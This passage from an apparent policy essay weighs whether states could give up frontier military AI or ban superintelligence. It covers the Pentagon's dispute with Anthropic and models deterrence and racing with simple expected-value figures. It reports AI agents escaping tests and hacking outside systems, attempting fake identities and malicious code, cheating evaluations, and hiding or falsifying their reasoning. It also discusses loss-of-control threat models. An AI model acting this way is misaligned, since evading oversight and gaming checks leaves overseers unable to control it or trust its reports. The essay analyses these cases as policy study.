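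A ban can also change what soldiers think. Crootof observes that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, without mentioning the treaty. She thinks the landmine ban likewise helped to stigmatize mines. Once an army stops buying a weapon, it stops training with it and testing better versions. Its officers build their careers on other things, and twenty years later they will sincerely say that they do not need it.

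The other explanations can be circular in the same way, if we infer a taboo from the fact that nobody used a weapon or decide that inspections must have been good enough because a treaty was signed. H is probably the easiest of the three to abuse, since nobody can measure moral credit and a defender of the taboo theory can always assume there was enough of it.

The best protection is to rely on what officials wrote and spent before the ban. That evidence is clear for American germ weapons, which most officials thought had little military value, and for nuclear weapons, which all five powers had built at great expense. It is less clear for gas, because the Pentagon's doubts about its usefulness grew while the president was already negotiating.

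Evidence from after a ban can also help if staying in the treaty has become a disadvantage. Both conventions let a member leave on about three months' notice, but no state has left either one, not even the five that left the landmine convention. This suggests members don't think they need chemical or biological weapons, although a government that wanted them might prefer to stay in and cheat, as Syria did.

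## Could armed forces do without frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, translate intercepted messages and help plan a military campaign. No treaty forbids it, so officials' writing and spending show how they value it without the influence of a ban. The American evidence suggests that the armed forces could do without any one company's model, but that their leaders would not give up frontier AI altogether while China has it.

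### What armies use it for

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Many of the public details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. From March 2025 the Pentagon had special national security versions of Claude, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the military's terms of use permitted Claude's use in foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. An appeals court order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), says the Pentagon used Claude "in connection with various military operations".

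*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists the main military uses of AI as collecting and analysing intelligence, advising commanders, recommending targets, steering vehicles and doing routine office work. It cites the recent wars in the Middle East and Ukraine as demonstrations.

Ukraine shows why an army under pressure wants more AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) cites an estimate that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. A drone that guides itself over the last stretch does not need the signal there. If self-guidance raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, an army would need 2.5 drones for each hit instead of ten. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could pursue and strike a target without further human help once they had locked on to it.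 In March 2026, Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI models.

These drones are weaker evidence of frontier AI's military value than they seem, because the software that steers a cheap drone has to run on a small chip and is far simpler than a model like Claude. Frontier models matter more in headquarters, intelligence agencies and cyber units, where much of the work is secret.

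### Military utility, question by question

The five questions about gas, germs and nuclear weapons apply to AI too, beginning with whether it works.

Frontier AI seems to work for analysis and software. Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the dispute over terms of use, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and the government did not contest this. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since September 2025), told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting where he was threatening it, so he had little reason to flatter. Neither statement shows how much the military's decisions improved. Success is easier to check in computer security, where one can test whether a flaw lets an attacker in.

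Control is a weaker point, since nobody can fully predict when a model will misread its instructions or invent a fact. But a bad translation does not drift downwind, and an analyst can often check it before anyone acts on it. Control is therefore tolerable for an intelligence summary and poor for a weapon that picks its own targets. (Whether a very capable system might escape its owner's control altogether is a separate problem.)

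A country can protect itself against some uses of AI, for example by repairing software flaws, but it has to find the flaws before an attacker does, and frontier models can help with that. Even a government with no plans to attack anyone therefore has reason to want frontier AI, whereas any country could issue gas masks without owning poison gas.

People did all of this work before 2024, so armed forces could replace frontier AI with more analysts, planners and programmers, though people are much slower. A staff that takes a day to plan an operation can manage if the enemy's staff also takes a day, but not if the enemy takes an hour.

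Whether rivals have AI therefore matters a great deal, as it did with gas, which the United States kept almost entirely because the Soviet Union had it. But American leaders think they are ahead in AI, which they never thought about gas. Hegseth has listed the country's advantages in computing, models, capital and combat data, and a government that expects to stay ahead gains less from an agreement to stop. AI would also remain useful if no rival had it, because armies would still need to maintain engines and move supplies.

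### An "AI-first" force

In a Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and ordered every part of the department to become "AI-first". The memorandum starts seven projects. One develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and a third gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading American models.

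Hegseth ordered that the newest models be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems may lose funding. He also accepted that the models would sometimes not do what people intended, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

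In 1969 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs barely defended germ weapons in front of Nixon. Nobody in the Pentagon's leadership is so lukewarm about AI, but the enthusiasm comes from the top. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, has stressed that the department historically made too little use of AI. In 1989 the president overruled a military that wanted gas weapons, whereas in 2026 civilian leaders are ordering the military to use AI. Their orders are good evidence of what those leaders believe, but weaker evidence that soldiers have found they need AI.

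President Trump has said of the rivalry with China that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leaders also appear to value AI highly. Lonergan reports that AI is central to China's latest five-year plan, which calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of ...". A 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. But these are an economic plan and a diplomatic statement, so they are weaker evidence of what Chinese commanders want than Hegseth's memorandum is of what the Pentagon wants.

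### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used its model.

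Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that the model was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it". The Pentagon formally applied the label in early March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the department still required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

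Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label, saying it did not want judges managing how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on the label applied under the other law, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The judge noted that the government had treated Anthropic as essential, not dangerous, when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and that officials were still discussing work with the company on a newer model, Mythos.

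The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The department had excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at saboteurs and hostile states, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases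 since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Although the Pentagon fought hard over Claude, it managed without the model. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and in September the department's chief technology officer said that it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Hegseth's strategy also requires systems whose components the department can swap quickly. But the best substitute for a frontier model is evidently another frontier model. A ban would remove all frontier models at once, and nothing in the dispute suggests that the Pentagon would accept that. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that troops depend on.

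The dispute is less informative about autonomous weapons. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon by arguing that the supplier of a "mission-critical" system should not keep control over its lawful military uses. A government could hold that view about any important supplier, so the Pentagon's refusal to accept the limit does not prove that it planned to let Claude choose whom to kill.

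### Why "no AI" is not like "no gas"

It is usually much harder to tell whether an army is using AI than whether a shell contains gas. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which improve many other things. Many military uses of AI, such as predicting when an engine will fail or sorting photographs, involve no weapon. Scharre and Lamberth liken "no AI" to states in the late nineteenth century promising "no industrialization" in war. Such a promise would have left it unclear whether an army could move its troops on a civilian railway or buy rifles from a factory.

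The biological convention partly resolves this difficulty by banning germs according to their purpose, which leaves medicine alone. That test would be harder to apply to AI. A vaccine laboratory has no peaceful reason to load tons of germs into bombs, but the same model can be used, unchanged, to plan deliveries of food or ammunition. Still, states have banned particular industrial products, including gas, and Scharre and Lamberth think states could also ban particular uses of AI.

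AI also has a civilian value that germ and gas weapons never had. Dasdan compares it with the older weapons on eight dimensions, and these six bear most directly on whether states could give it up:

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military use | Limited | Limited, though enrichment is partly observable | Not possible |
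| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Both stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Difficulty of entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and use |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical, none for biological | Materials are observable | Difficult, though large computing sites are partly observable |

These are Dasdan's own judgments, as he says, and some are too strong. In answering "none", he ignores human staff and how easily the Pentagon replaced Claude. He also claims that every civilian advance in AI adds to military potential, which is doubtful for, say, a better system for reading mammograms. But he is right that economic competition would drive AI forward even if armed forces lost interest.

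We can add this civilian value to the earlier inequality for whether a state accepts an equal ban. The state now accepts if

qD + H > V(1 − s) + C

where C is the civilian value it would lose. The left side is still the gain from joining, and V(1 − s) the military utility given up. For gas and germs, C was close to zero, because both conventions let members keep their chemical plants and vaccine laboratories. In the invented figures for gas in 1991, the state gained 12.6, lost 2 and accepted. If the ban had also cost it 15 in civilian value, the loss would have been 17 and it would have refused, even though it could easily do without the weapon.

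A treaty could keep C low by banning only military AI, but a member would still have the models, computers and engineers, and could turn them to military use within weeks. Preventing that would mean restricting the civilian industry too.

### How much of this is hype?

Officials have overrated weapons before. In 1989 Pentagon planners called gas "a decisive weapon", and within a few years the armed forces had stopped asking for it. The claims for AI come largely from companies that sell it and officials whose plans depend on it. Hegseth's strategy bases future funding partly on how much each system is used, which gives staff a reason to use AI whether or not it helps. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring progress on its project to link sensors, commanders and weapons through AI-assisted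 networks (mentioned in Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). If the Pentagon still needed such a framework, it probably could not say how much the project had achieved.

Hardly anyone outside an army had a use for nerve gas, but companies pay for AI in ordinary business and soon notice if it fails. The usefulness of AI is therefore unlikely to be mostly an illusion, although its success in business is weak evidence of how well it works in battle.

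Unreliability is a more serious problem. At a hearing in May 2026, one appeals judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", and another worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both later sided with the Pentagon, which was replacing Claude with models that have the same defect. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, which better reasoning did not eliminate. These were role-playing exercises with models that are now old, so the exact results may no longer hold, but they are still a good reason to keep such systems away from decisions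 about war.

AI's unreliability rules out some military uses but leaves many others, including most of what the Pentagon was already using Claude for, so it is not a reason for an army to give up AI. By contrast, the delay and uncertainty of germ weapons made them unsuitable in 1969 for retaliation, the main use anyone had found for them.

The best argument that they could is that armies need AI but not frontier AI. Dasdan points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose reasoning models and smaller copies of them were a sign in early 2025 that technical advances can spread quickly. Models that anyone can download are now some months behind the best closed ones. An army can run such a model on its own computers, where no supplier can withdraw it, which matters to countries without a leading AI company. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in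 India lost access to them overnight, according to Constantin.

A six-month-old model is probably good enough for translation or maintenance, but it may not be for finding flaws in an enemy's software, because whoever finds a flaw first can use it or repair it. Hegseth's 30-day rule suggests that he thinks a few months matter for every use, though he has offered no evidence for this. If he is wrong, a great power might be able to do without frontier models, provided its rivals did too. But a total ban on military AI would be even harder to enforce, because so many people already have cheap older models.

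### Indispensable in a different way from the bomb

Even if great powers cannot do without AI, it differs from nuclear weapons in how often it is used. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which gave a taboo on their use time to form. The Pentagon wants its staff to use AI every day, mostly for work that nobody would find shocking. A taboo might still form around particular uses, such as machines that decide whom to kill, but it is unlikely to form around AI as a whole.

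AI also spreads more easily than nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz repeat three contrasts that Graham Allison and Henry Kissinger drew between the two in 2023. Private companies are developing AI, whereas governments developed the bomb. AI is digital, so it needs no stock of special material. It also changes so fast that negotiators may be discussing last year's technology. The second contrast is weaker than it sounds, because training a frontier model takes a huge amount of computing that few organisations can afford. But once a model exists, a thief can copy it, which isn't possible with a warhead.

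For a treaty, the most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI does not clearly deter. A nuclear power can show its missiles to an enemy that still cannot stop them. But many of AI's advantages, like those of germ weapons, disappear when the enemy learns about them. For example, a government that revealed a flaw it had found in a rival's air defence software would help the rival repair it. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure", but does not explain how this would work. AI may still deter indirectly, by making ordinary forces stronger.

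Fujimoto and Benz also mention a proposed balance called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that made a bid for AI dominance. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from building AI that could give them that dominance.

The five nuclear powers have defended their special status by arguing that their weapons prevent war. The United States and China would find it much harder to make that argument for a treaty that let them keep frontier AI and denied it to everyone else. They would also be asking other countries to give up a source of economic growth. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by promising help with civilian nuclear energy.

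## Would any state want an AI it could not control?

Armed forces want today's frontier AI because it mostly does what they ask. Companies are now trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Some researchers and campaigners argue that nobody could control such a system, not even the government that owned it. If they are right, superintelligence would be useless as a weapon, and even the strongest countries would gain from a treaty that bans it for everyone.

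### A race with no winner

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The physicist Max Tegmark, then president of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, replied that this would start a "suicide race". In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) argued that AI better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very fast. Nobody knows how to control such a system or reliably give it goals that match our own. Countries in a race would have no time to find out, and would be tempted to hand over more and more decisions to the AI. The winner would probably lose control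 of the systems that had kept it safe. A few days earlier he had told Euronews (2024) that nobody would care about nationality if humanity went extinct.

Anthony Aguirre, who now runs the institute, makes a similar argument in a paper called *Control Inversion*. A tool gives power to its user, but he expects AI to "absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent and autonomous, according to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to the paper's summary, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, control would require people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre thinks this is essentially impossible with a superintelligence, because people would be competing with something faster and more strategic than themselves.

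In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any government that understood the danger would join a ban and help enforce it, because its leaders want to live. They point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because North Korea did want the weapons, which frighten enemies and are fairly safe for their owner until somebody fires one.

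Their case therefore depends on superintelligence being dangerous as soon as it exists. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that it would be. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June 2026, Miotti (2026) writes that people decide when to use today's deadliest weapons, whereas a superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives. He concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building it. In a September article for Time, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

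Some people with military experience agree. Miotti notes that Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined a call in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence. But the serving Joint Chiefs supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and no comparable group of serving commanders has asked for a ban on superintelligence.

### The 1969 objections, applied to AI

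The scientists who advised Nixon to give up germ weapons had similar worries on a smaller scale. They worried that the area of effect was uncertain, that diseases could spread, and that spores could last for decades. A superintelligence that escaped its owner could be worse in all three ways. It might copy itself to computers in any country, including the owner's, and if it killed everyone, the harm would be permanent.

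The owner of a superintelligence would also have less protection than the owner of a biological weapon. An army can vaccinate its troops against its own germs and keep the germs locked up. Making them is still dangerous, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk showed, but that accident ended after killing dozens of people. If Miotti is right, a government could not safely keep a superintelligence in reserve. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* draws the same contrast with nuclear weapons, which need human operators.

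The comparison fails in an important respect, because no country has a substitute for a superintelligence that obeyed its owner. The United States could give up biological weapons, however deadly they were, because its other forces could take their place.

Tegmark proposes "Tool AI" as a substitute, which he expects to strengthen industry, science, health care and defence while remaining under human control. If nobody can control superintelligence, Tool AI is a good substitute because there is little to replace. But if a rival might succeed, ordinary AI might be no match for a superintelligence that worked as its owner intended. American nuclear weapons were a better substitute for germ weapons, because they could deter a Soviet germ attack however well Soviet germs worked. The countries that most need a substitute for superintelligence are therefore the ones that doubt Tegmark's argument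 that it cannot be controlled.

Cheating would also matter much more than it did with biological weapons, where the US government thought a country could gain little by cheating. A country that secretly built an uncontrollable superintelligence would gain nothing either, but it might kill everyone, including its own people. Giving up the technology would therefore protect a country very little unless others gave it up too.

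Superintelligence is also harder to test than germ weapons were. The American military could test its germs at sea, but nobody can run a full trial of a superintelligence without building one. If Aguirre is right, a failed trial would itself be the disaster. Researchers can test weaker models, but they have to guess how far the results apply to stronger ones.

The Soviet Union pursued biological weapons despite the danger to itself, and its planners seem to have expected other countries to suffer most of the harm. Leaders who think they can keep an AI's failures from harming their own country might make the same mistake.

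### How much risk would make it worthless?

Whether superintelligence looks like a prize depends on how likely its owner is to lose control. Suppose a state gains G if control succeeds and loses L if control fails, and that failure has probability p. The expected value of building it is

(1 − p)G − pL

which is zero when p = G/(G + L). If G is 100 and L is 900, the break-even probability is 100/1,000, or 10%. A government that puts p at 2% expects to gain 80 (98 − 18). A government that puts it at 20% expects to lose 100 (80 − 180).

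The figures are invented, but they show how two governments could agree about what superintelligence might do for them and how bad a failure would be, yet disagree about whether to ban it. The first government would see it as similar to the bomb, while the second would see it as a worse version of germ weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reasoning. They concede that some reckless country might build superintelligence if it had a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. With the figures above, that country would expect to gain 50, but they think the real odds are far worse.

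The break-even point also depends on how large the decision-maker considers the loss. A government that counts the loss as 9,900, perhaps because it gives weight to future generations, should refuse to build if p is above 1%. A dictator who expects to be overthrown and killed anyway might count the loss as only 100, and for him building would be worth the risk if p is below 50%.

Countries without a leading AI company have little to gain and as much to lose as countries that have one. If such a country would gain 5 and lose 900, its break-even point is about 0.6%. This may be partly why smaller countries have been more active on the issue. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring in September that AI must stay under human control. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern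 AI the next day. Signing does not commit a country to a ban, since a government that wants superintelligence also wants it under control, and may believe it will stay that way.

American leaders talk as if advanced AI were a prize to be won. Trump said in July that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", a remark Greminger (2026) reports with some alarm in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, that the leader in superintelligence would have "a decisive military advantage", so the United States had to win. He also saw a danger of self-destruction, but thought only American leadership could realistically produce a nonproliferation regime to prevent it. That suggests a regime closer to the unequal Nuclear Non-Proliferation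 Treaty than to the Biological Weapons Convention.

### What if a rival builds it anyway?

The calculation so far assumes that a country loses nothing by holding back. But states may race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse, according to an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research group.

We can add a rival to the example. Suppose a rival that builds superintelligence and controls it costs the state 100, while a loss of control by either side costs both of them 900. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system decides the outcome. The state then expects:

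| Chance of failure and the state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, state holds back | 0 | −116 |
| 2%, state builds | 80 | −18 |
| 20%, state holds back | 0 | −260 |
| 20%, state builds | −100 | −180 |

If the risk is 2%, the state does better by building the AI whether or not its rival does. Both would be slightly better off with a ban than with a race, but each would be tempted to break the ban. At 20%, the state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too, and would race only out of fear that the rival was building. A ban would then be much easier to keep, because neither side would want to cheat and each would mainly need reassurance that the other was holding back.

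The Lowy objection is therefore right that frightened governments may still race. But it leaves out the possibility that racing makes failure more likely, as Tegmark argues it would. If a race raised the risk from 20% to 40%, the state would expect to lose 360 by joining in and 260 by leaving its rival to build carefully alone. In this example, staying out is the better choice if racing pushes the risk above about 29%.

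A race to build superintelligence could also lead to war before anyone finished. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the usual assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. They argue that if these assumptions are true, war between great powers and loss of control both become more likely. A nuclear-armed country that expected to lose everything when its rival finished would have a strong reason to attack first.

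Tegmark hoped the United States and China would see this for themselves. At a 2024 conference in Lisbon, he predicted that both governments would step in to ensure safety standards, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*. Trump's speech at the United Nations suggests that the United States, at least, is not ready to do this by treaty.

### What do we know about the risk?

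Companies have already had trouble containing much weaker systems during tests. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. These incidents worried governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the text of the September declaration, cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards.

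In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Mills reports that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

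Mills describes two technical reasons for concern. The first is that developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at finding ways to cheat, including by bypassing safeguards. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but her sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If this gets worse, an unsafe model could pass its safety tests.

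The report is good evidence that many people who know these models well doubt current methods of control, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. The sources were anonymous, and Mills notes that the internal models do not yet surpass humans in virtually every field. A model can also be unsafe to release for reasons that have little to do with disobedience, such as its usefulness to criminals. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

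The companies have not always agreed about how serious the problem is. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. The same month Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were judging their own products and had commercial reasons to continue.

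Some individual researchers are much gloomier. One who left Anthropic in September said the field has no reliable way to align AI with human wishes, only methods that "nudge" it towards better behaviour (Fortune, 2026). In October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A government that used that number as p in the first example would expect to lose 400 by building. But the number is Irving's personal judgment about an event with no precedent, and other experts give very different figures.

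Aguirre went further in September and said that the companies "have already lost control of their products", which overstates what has happened. Their models have broken out of tests and attacked outside systems, but the companies can still shut them down, as Anthropic did in June when the US government restricted two of its models. The summer's incidents still make a very low estimate of the risk harder to defend, because the companies struggled to contain systems far less capable than the one they hope to build.

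### Could control work, at least for a while?

The case for banning superintelligence becomes much weaker if researchers learn to control it. A government that had put the risk of losing control at 20% might lower its estimate to 2% and start to want the technology. A ban that rests only on that risk would then lose the support of the countries closest to building the technology. Their rivals would still want a ban, but now because they feared the countries that had superintelligence, roughly as countries without nuclear weapons fear those that have them.

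Miotti replies that even if one scientist found a solution, another company or country could still go ahead without it. That is a good reason to regulate everyone, but a less convincing reason for a country that had solved the problem to give up its own system, because it could try to stop the others instead.

An objection that is harder to answer is that AI may keep becoming more valuable until it becomes uncontrollable. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Miotti means this as a warning, but an army could also see it as evidence of an extraordinary weapon. Germ weapons never tempted American commanders in this way, because making the germs deadlier did not make them work any faster.

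Developing AI in small steps can make the temptation stronger. Suppose each new generation of models gives a government a 99% chance of 10 units of benefit and a 1% chance of a disaster that does 900 units of harm. Each step has an expected value of 0.9 (9.9 − 9), so it seems just worth taking. After ten steps, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the risk were 2%, no step would be worth taking, but a government could not easily tell 1% from 2% for an event that had never happened.

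Nobody knows at what point AI would become uncontrollable, either. A system might do so before it reaches superintelligence, meaning that it outperforms people at everything, or it might remain controllable for some time afterwards. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, discusses whether the greatest risks may come in the ambiguous period before AGI. Its contributors also argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. A ban that begins only at superintelligence might come too late, while one that begins well below it would take away models that armies and companies already find useful. The line between offensive and defensive research in the 1969 decision was also unclear, but much less of value lay near it.

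Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for many years, considers a ban premature. He told the Financial Times in 2023 that debate about human extinction should wait until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He has a point, since vague rules against something nobody knows how to build could hold back useful research. But his case for waiting looks much weaker now that an unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years.

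Waiting also makes a ban politically harder. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies had come to depend on them, whereas the Pentagon is already reorganising itself around frontier AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) draft a treaty that they think would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

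## Which limits on AI could great powers accept equally?

Governments could limit AI by banning superintelligence for everyone, letting the leading countries keep AI that others are forbidden to have, threatening to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead, or forbidding a few particular uses. Researchers, officials or company leaders have proposed each of these, and in 2026 the United States and China took some small steps of their own. If great powers accept equal bans only on weapons they can do without, bans on particular uses should be the first they accept.

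### A ban on superintelligence for everyone

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the most detailed proposal for an equal ban. Article I would prohibit every party from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means" or letting anyone under its jurisdiction do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows when research would reach that point, the parties would also give up activities that "materially advance" towards it.

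Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the amount of calculation used in training. It measures this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
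| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

The upper limit is below the amount of compute used to train some existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

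Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just small enough to avoid inspection therefore couldn't train a banned model quickly.

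This works only while training methods stay much the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would match what takes 10²⁴ today. They would therefore also restrict research into better methods, and check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Chips are expensive and hard to hide, as battleships were in the 1920s, but research is more like the work of a germ laboratory and would be much harder to verify.

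The ban would apply equally to all states, but they would not have equal control over it. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. France or India would need permission from both to train a medium-sized model. The Biological Weapons Convention also gives some states more power than others, since five of them can veto an investigation, but no state needs their permission to open a laboratory.

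The history of the older weapons suggests that the two governments will refuse such a ban as long as they think they could control superintelligence. Even if they came to think they could not, a ban would require them to give up the civilian benefits of better models, whereas Nixon did not have to give up a civilian industry when he renounced biological weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets and hurting financial markets.

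The prediction has held so far. Neither government has proposed anything like this, and in September Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. But governments ignore most treaties that nonprofits draft, so their silence is only weak evidence for the prediction.

### Letting the leaders keep more

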